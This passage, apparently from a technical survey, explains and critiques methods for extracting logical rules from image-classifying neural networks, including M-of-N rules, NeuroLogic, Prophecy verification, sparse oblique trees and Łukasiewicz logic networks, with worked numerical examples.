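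All the loss comes from predicting the bits. For the Japanese characters, an average of about 67 of the 256 bits were wrong, so about 74% were right. That is not impressive, because always predicting a unit's more common state would be right 61–74% of the time, depending on the dataset. Chan and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did this test on only three datasets of small greyscale images.

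A binary network also loses accuracy before anyone extracts a rule from it. Chan and colleagues trained a second network of the same shape, with binary weights but ordinary ReLU activations. On handwritten digits, the two were almost equally accurate, at 99.7% with ReLU and 99.0% with binary activations. The gap was much larger on photographs of house numbers (95.0% and 73.1%) and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 (91.1% and 65.4%). Where the size of an activation carries useful information, making the network binary shifts the loss of accuracy from rule extraction to the network itself.

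### Logic that survives rounding

How much rounding changes the output depends on the head, so another option is to design a head that gives the same answer before and after rounding. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) does this with Gödel logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to numbers between 0 and 1. "And" becomes the minimum of two values, "or" the maximum, and "not $x$" becomes $1-x$. Rounding the inputs at 0.5 and then applying the formula gives the same result as applying the formula and then rounding, provided no input is exactly 0.5.

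Multiplication, another common way to extend "and", doesn't have this property. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 both round to 1, and 1 AND 1 is 1. Their minimum is 0.6, which also rounds to 1, but their product is 0.48, which rounds to 0.

The researchers don't have to know the formula in advance. Their language has a choice operator, written $[a,b]$, that stands for either $a$ or $b$, and training adjusts a weight for each option. By design, exactly one option always has a weight above 0.5, so the researchers can read off a definite formula at any point in training.

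They tested this on a visual version of noughts and crosses. Each of the nine cells holds a picture of a handwritten digit, with 0 standing for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank. A small convolutional network turns each picture into three numbers, and the logic above it determines whether X has won. The only training label is the result of the game, so no label specifies which output should mean X.

After training, Bizzaro and Daniele checked which digits each output responded to and named the three outputs X, O and blank. With formulas written as an "or" of several conjunctions, 4 of 30 training runs found the exactly correct rule, which lists the eight ways to complete a line. These names are unusually well supported because the researchers knew that a cell has only three possible states and could check each output against them. There is no such complete list of what a photograph of a kitchen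 could show.

Lossless rounding guarantees only that the formula treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike both before and after rounding. If the right answer depends on the difference between them, the formula can't use that difference in either case, and training has to fit the data some other way.

### Explaining a network or producing another one

Retraining a classifier so that its filters become easier to describe doesn't help a company that wants to know how the classifier it has already deployed works, because retraining changes the filters. Kasioumis and colleagues show a filter that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before Elite BackProp and only to trees afterwards, so the label "trees" suits the new filter but would be wrong for the original.

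The version of the 2025 method without a classification loss is the extreme case. The network's own head is right 26% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing on each image set, while the rules are right 79% of the time. The rules are therefore the classifier rather than an explanation of the network's decisions, as Padalkar and colleagues recognise when they call the result a stand-alone model. The vision transformer with the sparse layer has no head other than the rules, so fidelity isn't defined for it.

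For the other versions, fidelity measures agreement with the retrained network. These studies did not measure agreement with the network that ordinary training would have produced, and the accuracies only set limits on it. With two rooms, the ordinary network is 97% accurate and the best new rules are 98% accurate, so they agree on at least 95% of the pictures. With ten rooms, the accuracies are 70% and 61%, so the two could agree on as few as 31%.

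The version most relevant to an existing classifier added the new loss after 50 epochs of normal training, so it started from a network that had already learned the task. Its rules were no more accurate than those from Elite BackProp. The large gains came from versions that used the new loss from the start, which is only an option when building a new classifier.

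## Rules that use counts, fitted thresholds or real values

Someone explaining a network already in use can't retrain its filters, but can choose a richer kind of rule. ERIC and NeSyFOLD set each filter's threshold from the mean or spread of its norms, regardless of class, and join the resulting bits with "and". A rule can instead count how many of its conditions hold, fit its thresholds to the decision it explains, or add up the real values.

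### Counting conditions

An M-of-N rule holds if at least M of its N conditions hold. For example, take

$$\text{2-of-}\{\text{crowd},\ \text{car},\ \neg\,\text{grass}\}\rightarrow\text{street}.$$

A picture with a crowd and cars beside some grass meets two conditions, so the rule applies. A crowd on grass with no cars meets only one. Written with "and" and "or", the left side becomes

$$(\text{crowd}\wedge\text{car})\vee(\text{crowd}\wedge\neg\,\text{grass})\vee(\text{car}\wedge\neg\,\text{grass}).$$

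The reduction grows quickly. For example, a 5-of-13 rule replaces 1,287 conjunctions. But counting makes a rule shorter without adding information. Two pictures with the same bits have the same count, so the inputs (4, 2) and (2, 4) from the $2a-3b$ example still get the same answer.

Researchers used M-of-N rules on small networks in the early 1990s. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, revived them and also fitted the thresholds. They explain one unit at a time in terms of the units that feed it:

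1. Choose the threshold for the target unit that gives the most information about the network's predicted class.
2. For each input unit, choose the threshold that gives the most information about whether the target is on.
3. Negate the conditions for inputs with negative weights, and order the inputs by the size of their weights.
4. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M. Keep the best rule.

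A filter has a value at every position, so the method uses only the position with the most informative threshold, which gives one rule per filter.

"Information" here means the fall in entropy, $-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$, where $p_y$ is the share of class $y$ in a group. Suppose a filter's values are 4, 5, 6 and 9 on four streets and 0, 1, 2 and 7 on four forests:

| Threshold | Above | Below | Information gained |
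|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 streets, 1 forest | 3 forests | 0.55 bits |
| 4.25 (the mean) | 3 streets, 1 forest | 1 street, 3 forests | 0.19 bits |
| 8 | 1 street | 3 streets, 4 forests | 0.14 bits |

The fitted threshold is 3, whereas a threshold at the mean puts one street on the wrong side. Because step 2 runs separately for each target, the same filter may count as on above 3 in one rule and above 6 in another. Together, the rules keep more than one bit per filter. But "on" no longer has a fixed meaning, so a label that suits the filter in one rule may not suit it in another.

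To choose among rules, Odense and d'Avila Garcez minimise

$$L=E+\beta C,\qquad C=\frac{\log\big(M\binom{N}{M}\big)}{\log(\text{largest possible value of } M\binom{N}{M})}.$$

$E$ is the share of inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. The product $M\binom{N}{M}$ is the number of conditions in the rule when written out with "and" and "or". They illustrate this with a first-layer unit that reads 25 pixels, in a network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The errors in the table are theirs, and the other figures follow from the formula:

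| Rule | $E$ | $C$ | $L$ at $\beta=0$ | $L$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $L$ at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| 1-of-1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** |

(The paper prints these errors with percent signs. It does the same with an error of 0.013 for a layer that its own table lists as 98.7% accurate, so they are probably fractions.)

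### Which layers have short rules

The main experiments used three networks trained on MNIST, each with two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 units and an output layer. The researchers fed every rule the network's own values from the layer below, so errors couldn't build up as they did in ERIC's chains.

In the ordinary ReLU network, only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The dense layer was the hardest to describe. It takes its input from the last filters, so its rules would have been about the filters closest to the decision. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that this layer has many inputs that are each too weak to be included in a rule but matter in total.

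Replacing ReLU with tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, made the rules for the first three layers much shorter at little cost in accuracy. This fits the older assumption that rounding does less harm to units that saturate. In the third network, the first three layers learned to reconstruct pictures instead of classifying them, and the output layer had no accurate rules of any length. (The paper's abstract nevertheless counts such networks among those with easily explained output layers.)

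With $\beta=0.1$, the output-layer rules were 98.7% accurate on MNIST and 98.8% on Fashion MNIST. The rules are less impressive than these figures suggest, because each one only tests whether a picture belongs to a single class. With ten equally common digits, a rule that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time. If each of the ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of pictures, at least one rule could be wrong on as many as 13% of them.

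The rules agreed closely with the network on ordinary pictures, but not on altered ones. In a small extra test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez slightly altered 1,000 digits to mislead the network, which then got all of them wrong. The most detailed rules got 376 right, so they disagreed with the network on at least that many. The researchers see the rules as a possible defence against such attacks, but the rules failed as an explanation of the network on these pictures.

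### Thresholds for each class: NeuroLogic

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method that fits thresholds only for the units that matter most to a given class. In a ResNet, it uses the average $z_i$ of each of the last feature maps. The network's head multiplies each $z_i$ by a weight $w_{ci}$ and adds up the products to get the score for class $c$. NeuroLogic averages each product over the pictures in the class and keeps the filters with the highest mean products, which are called salient.

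Ranking by $w_{ci}z_i$ doesn't depend on a filter's scale, as filter tagging did, because multiplying the filter's output by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the product unchanged. But a large product may not affect the decision. A filter that adds 5 to the scores for both kitchens and bathrooms may be salient for both, although it doesn't change which of the two scores higher.

For each salient filter, the method tries evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and the filter's mean for the class, and keeps the one with the highest

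$$\text{purity}(t)=\text{share of the class with } z\ge t\;+\;\text{share of all other pictures with } z<t.$$

This purity differs from the measure of the same name that Jacovi and colleagues used for text filters. In the example with streets and forests, a threshold of 3 scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and a threshold at the mean scores 1.5. As with labels for rare concepts, a condition with a high score can still be weak evidence for the class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a purity of 1.8 can mean that fewer than 1% of the pictures above the threshold belong to the class.

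NeuroLogic therefore combines conditions, simply by listing the patterns that occur. Suppose five pictures of a class have the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101 on four filters. The rule joins the three distinct patterns with "or", which simplifies to

$$P_1\wedge P_2\wedge(P_3\vee P_4)\rightarrow c.$$

Every picture used to build a rule automatically satisfies it. The procedure keeps patterns that also occur in another class, so one picture can satisfy the rules for two classes. A new picture may have a pattern that isn't on any list.

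The last step, grounding, connects the conditions to the input. This is exact for a filter in the first layer of a simple network, because "the unit exceeds $t$" is a linear inequality in the inputs. Geng and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that distinguishes three species of iris from four flower measurements. One species, versicolor, had no units of its own. They explain that a network can recognise such a class by the absence of the other classes' features, so its rule may consist entirely of negated conditions.

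For a ResNet, they enlarge the filter's map to the size of the picture, cover the most active region and run the network again. If the filter's average falls below the threshold, they count the region as a cause of the filter being on. A person then looks at such regions from many pictures and names what the regions share. One resulting rule recognises a dog by its nose, legs and ears.

Covering part of a picture gives better evidence than overlap alone, because it shows that the filter depends on that part. But covering the place where a filter responds most will usually lower its average activation, whatever that place contains. The test therefore supports the claim that this region turned the filter on, but a person still has to judge whether to call the filter a nose detector. Covering noses in some pictures and equally dark, round patches in others would test whether that name is right.

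### What a proof covers: Prophecy

Prophecy (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also extracts rules from the units of one layer, but it can then prove some of them. It builds a decision tree from the units' values, or from their on/off states with zero as the threshold. Each path to a leaf whose examples all have the same answer becomes a rule.

On MNIST, they applied it to a network with two convolutional layers followed by dense layers of 32 and 10 units. Both of these rules were right for every training picture they covered:

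| Rule | Conditions | Right on test pictures it covers | Share of the digit it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2", from on/off states of the 32 units | 15 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| "5", from values of the 10 units | 12 | 100% | 78.2% |

To prove a rule, Prophecy collects the training pictures that satisfy it and records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every unit in the layer. These limits define a box. Prophecy then passes the network to Marabou, a program that either finds a counterexample to a given statement or proves that none exists. For each digit other than the one the rule predicts, Marabou checks whether any input in the box gives that digit a higher score.

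Marabou proved the rule for "5" in 15 seconds. For "2" it excluded the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, after 20 minutes in all. When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the box, first by fixing the layer's values to those of a single picture and then by fixing the pixels too. The last attempt always succeeds, but it covers only that picture.

The quick proof is less impressive than it looks because the rule seems to assume most of the conclusion. The 10-unit layer has one unit per digit and appears to hold the class scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for every other digit except 9 to be at most 1,778.3, so 5 must outscore those eight digits. The verifier only had to prove that 5 also outscores 9, whose limit is 2,664. The rule for "2" uses the layer below, where the conclusion isn't obvious from the rule, and the verifier could not finish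 that proof.

None of these units has a concept label, and a proof doesn't need one. Naming a unit "loop" wouldn't affect the proof's validity, even if the name were wrong. The proof establishes that the network will give a certain answer for every input in the box, including combinations of pixels that don't look like anything. It doesn't cover a handwritten 5 with one pixel brighter than in any of the training pictures that satisfied the rule. Gopinath and colleagues have also used Prophecy to predict human-readable features instead of classes. These rules need testing on labelled pictures, because a verifier can compare two scores but has no formula for whether a picture shows a pedestrian.

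Freely fitted thresholds also make overfitting easy. In another experiment with Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that predict when CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions, correctly tells cars from trucks. They had 263,168 activations per picture and only 497 pictures. One rule for correct answers and one for mistakes were both perfect on the training pictures. On new pictures, the first was right 67.0% of the time and the second 36.4%. Gopinath and colleagues say the rules show potential, but these two appear to be little better than chance. The reported rates imply that the test set had 100 correct answers and 49 mistakes, so rules that picked pictures at random would have been right about 67.1% and 32.9% of the time.

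### Testing a weighted sum

Counts and fitted thresholds still examine one unit at a time. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use a sparse oblique tree, in which each test adds up several real values. An input $z$ goes left if

$$w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\dots+w_nz_n+w_0\ge 0$$

and right otherwise. "Oblique" refers to the slanted boundary that such a test draws, and "sparse" means that most of the weights are zero.

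For the head that computes $2a-3b$, one test with weights 2 and −3 and no constant settles the matter:

| Input $(a, b)$ | $2a-3b$ | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2 | class A |
| (2, 4) | −8 | class B |
| (8, 4) | 4 | class A |
| (1.2, 1) | −0.6 | class B |

The test has the same diagonal boundary as the head, so the two agree on every input apart from exact ties. It uses two leaves and no thresholds on the separate filters. Bologna's staircase could only approximate this line, with more steps needed to get closer.

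A real head has hidden layers and more classes, so the tree needs several tests and only approximates the head. The training algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization, starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights. It adjusts one test at a time, from the bottom up, while keeping the rest of the tree fixed. For every picture that reaches the test, it finds which branch would lead to the right answer, then fits the test's weights to send the picture that way. An L1 penalty pushes weights to zero. If all of a test's weights reach zero, the test sends every picture the same way and the algorithm removes it.

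The 2025 paper changes the penalty for test $i$ to $\lambda\,|R_i|^{\alpha}\,\lVert w_i\rVert_1$, where $|R_i|$ is the number of pictures that reach the test. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the earlier penalty, under which tests near the top keep many weights because so many pictures reach them. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty per picture is the same at every test for a given $\lVert w_i\rVert_1$.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tried this on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on Fashion MNIST. Its last convolutional layer passes on 400 activations, from 16 filters at 25 positions each. The trees replace the fully connected layers that follow.

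| Classifier on the 400 activations | Test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original fully connected layers | about 10.7% | 59,134 parameters |
| Sparse oblique tree | 11.7% | 11 tests, 12 leaves, 1,298 non-zero parameters |
| Tree with one activation per test, same algorithm | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |
| Tree with one activation per test, standard algorithm | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes |

The trees in the third and fourth rows could place a threshold anywhere and test the same activation repeatedly, so they didn't have to reduce it to one bit. They were still about ten points worse than the oblique tree and hundreds of times larger. Part of the loss in systems that extract rules about single filters, such as ERIC and NeSyFOLD, may therefore come from looking at filters one at a time, and finer thresholds alone wouldn't recover it. The size of the effect may not transfer to these systems, because one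 activation at one position carries less information than the norm of a whole feature map.

The oblique tree learned from the network's predictions instead of the true labels, but the paper reports error rates and not fidelity, which is how often the tree agrees with the network. With error rates of 11.7% and about 10.7%, the two could agree on anywhere from 78% to 99% of the test images.

Larger networks gave similar results. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) had earlier trained such trees on a VGG16 that classified images into 16 ImageNet classes with a test error of 6.8%. A tree with 39 nodes had an error of 7.9% and used 1,366 of the 8,192 activations. A smaller tree, with one leaf per class, had an error of 9.6% and used 408.

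Hada and colleagues also tested whether the weights reflect how the network itself works. ReLU activations are never negative, and the constants in their trees were close to zero, so setting every activation with a negative weight to zero keeps the sum from falling below zero and sends every picture down the same branch. In the $2a-3b$ example, setting $b$ to zero sends everything to class A. They designed such changes using the tree alone and applied them to the original network, for instance to make it put every picture in one chosen class. The network usually behaved as the tree predicted. This is stronger evidence than matching accuracy, because a tree that reached the same answers by unrelated means would predict the effects of these changes poorly.

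### Is a weighted sum still readable?

A test such as "2 × crowd − 3 × grass is positive, therefore street" is easy enough to follow. For a single picture, you can write out the sum: crowd contributes 8, grass takes away 6, and 2 remains. The tests in the Fashion MNIST tree are much longer, with 32 to 219 activations each (117 on average), and an input may pass through four of them. The shortest test separates sneakers from a few hundred bags, and the one that separates coats from shirts uses 193 activations. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán mention a tree with only about 220 non-zero parameters, but they don't state its error.

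All 400 activations come from 16 filters, so a name for each filter and a position would be enough to describe any term. But the researchers don't name the filters. They write that the precise meaning of such a feature is difficult to understand, and instead show which parts of the picture each test depends on. For each test, they add up the regions of the picture that affect its activations, counting each region in proportion to the size of that activation's weight. The test for sneakers and bags depends mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap.

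They then took a picture of an unusually shaped bag that the network had classified as a shoe and drew in the missing corner. Both the tree and the network changed their answer to "bag". The tree had led them to a change that worked on the network, though only for one picture. Their words describe parts of the picture but not what any filter detects there.

Even if someone named the filters, a short sum would still present three difficulties. One is scale, since a weight of 0.2 on a filter with large activations may matter more than a weight of 2 on a filter with small ones. Readers can account for this by comparing typical contributions (weight times activation). But the L1 penalty still penalizes a filter with large activations less, because it needs only a small weight. Unless the activations are first put on a common scale, their nearly arbitrary scale can influence which filters are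 kept.

The sign of a filter's weight can also mislead. If one filter responds to crowds and bright light, and another responds only to bright light, a test for streets can isolate the response to crowds by subtracting the second filter's output from the first's. The "bright light" filter then has a negative weight, although bright pictures are just as likely to be streets as dark ones. The weight cancels the first filter's response to light, so reading it as evidence against streets is a mistake even when the test is accurate.

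Finally, keeping the real values in a weighted sum makes the rule a better copy of the network, but it makes the labels harder to justify because each label has to fit every value of its filter. In a rule with a high threshold, "crowd" needs to describe only the pictures whose activations exceed the threshold. In a sum, an activation of 2 counts half as much as an activation of 4, so the label is right only if 2 means roughly half as much crowd. La Rosa and colleagues found that filters often respond to different things at different activation strengths, and no single noun can correctly label such a filter in a sum.

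### Logic with values between true and false

Many-valued logic offers another way to keep real numbers while still writing "and", "or" and "not". In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, truth values run from 0 to 1 and

$$x\otimes y=\max(0,\,x+y-1),\qquad x\oplus y=\min(1,\,x+y),\qquad \neg x=1-x.$$

The first is "and" and the second is "or". With 0.9 and 0.8, "and" gives 0.7. Unlike the Gödel logic that Bizzaro and Daniele used, this logic can give a different result if the inputs are rounded first. For example, "and" gives 0.4 for 0.7 and 0.7, which rounds to false although both inputs round to true.

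These operations only add, subtract and cut off at 0 and 1, which a neuron can also do. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, a single-author paper from September 2026, builds on a known result that some neurons are exactly equal to a formula in this logic. The conditions are strict:

- All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the activation function cuts the output off at 0 and 1.
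- Every weight is −1, 0 or 1.
- If $p$ weights are 1 and $n$ weights are −1, the bias is $1-p$, which makes the neuron an "and", or $n$, which makes it an "or". Inputs with a weight of −1 appear negated.

For example, weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of 0 give $\max(0, x-y)$, which is exactly "$x$ and not $y$". Whole-number weights are not enough to meet the conditions. Three weights of 1 with a bias of −1 fit neither case, although that neuron computes the 2-of-3 rule for inputs of 0 and 1. When a neuron fails the conditions, Leandro's method substitutes the most similar formula it can find, so the reading is approximate.

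If every neuron meets the conditions, the formula and the network are the same function and fidelity is 100%. Exactness doesn't make the formula easy to understand, however. After scaling $a$ and $b$ to lie between 0 and 1, one can write $2a-3b$, cut off at 0 and 1, with five such neurons:

$$x=a\otimes\neg b,\qquad F=\big(x\otimes\neg(b\otimes\neg x)\big)\oplus(x\otimes\neg b).$$

This correctly gives 0.2 for (0.4, 0.2) and 0 for (0.2, 0.4). For (0.5, 0.4) the formula gives 0, while "$a$ and not $b$" gives 0.1, so someone who simplified the whole formula to "$a$ and not $b$", as in ordinary logic, would change its output. The factors 2 and 3 are still there in the repetitions of $x$ and $b$, but few readers would notice them.

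Leandro tested three ways of pushing weights to whole numbers during training, using six tables of data with two classes each. The tables have 122 to 9,898 training rows and 17 to 111 columns, and none contains pictures. The highest average accuracy was 71.4%, on MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots. One of the ten runs on MONK-3 produced the formula $\neg(\text{body shape}\oplus\text{jacket colour})$, with 97.2% accuracy. Leandro calls it the only fully exact formula in the experiments. Its inputs are all 0 or 1, so it is an ordinary true-or-false rule and doesn't show what real values add.

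A rule for heart disease is a better demonstration, because it uses scaled measurements such as blood pressure, and its printed weights and biases also meet the conditions. It uses five of 22 columns and was 85.0% accurate. But in the results table, the same training method has an accuracy of 60.0% with no variation over ten runs, which means it normally gave every patient the same answer. The rule therefore comes from an unusually good run.

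A convolutional layer is much further from meeting the conditions than these small networks are, because its weights are real numbers and its ReLU outputs have no upper limit. One could instead scale the map summaries to lie between 0 and 1 and train only a new head of this kind. However, the method that found the MONK-3 formula already needed an approximation to handle 111 columns, and the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters.
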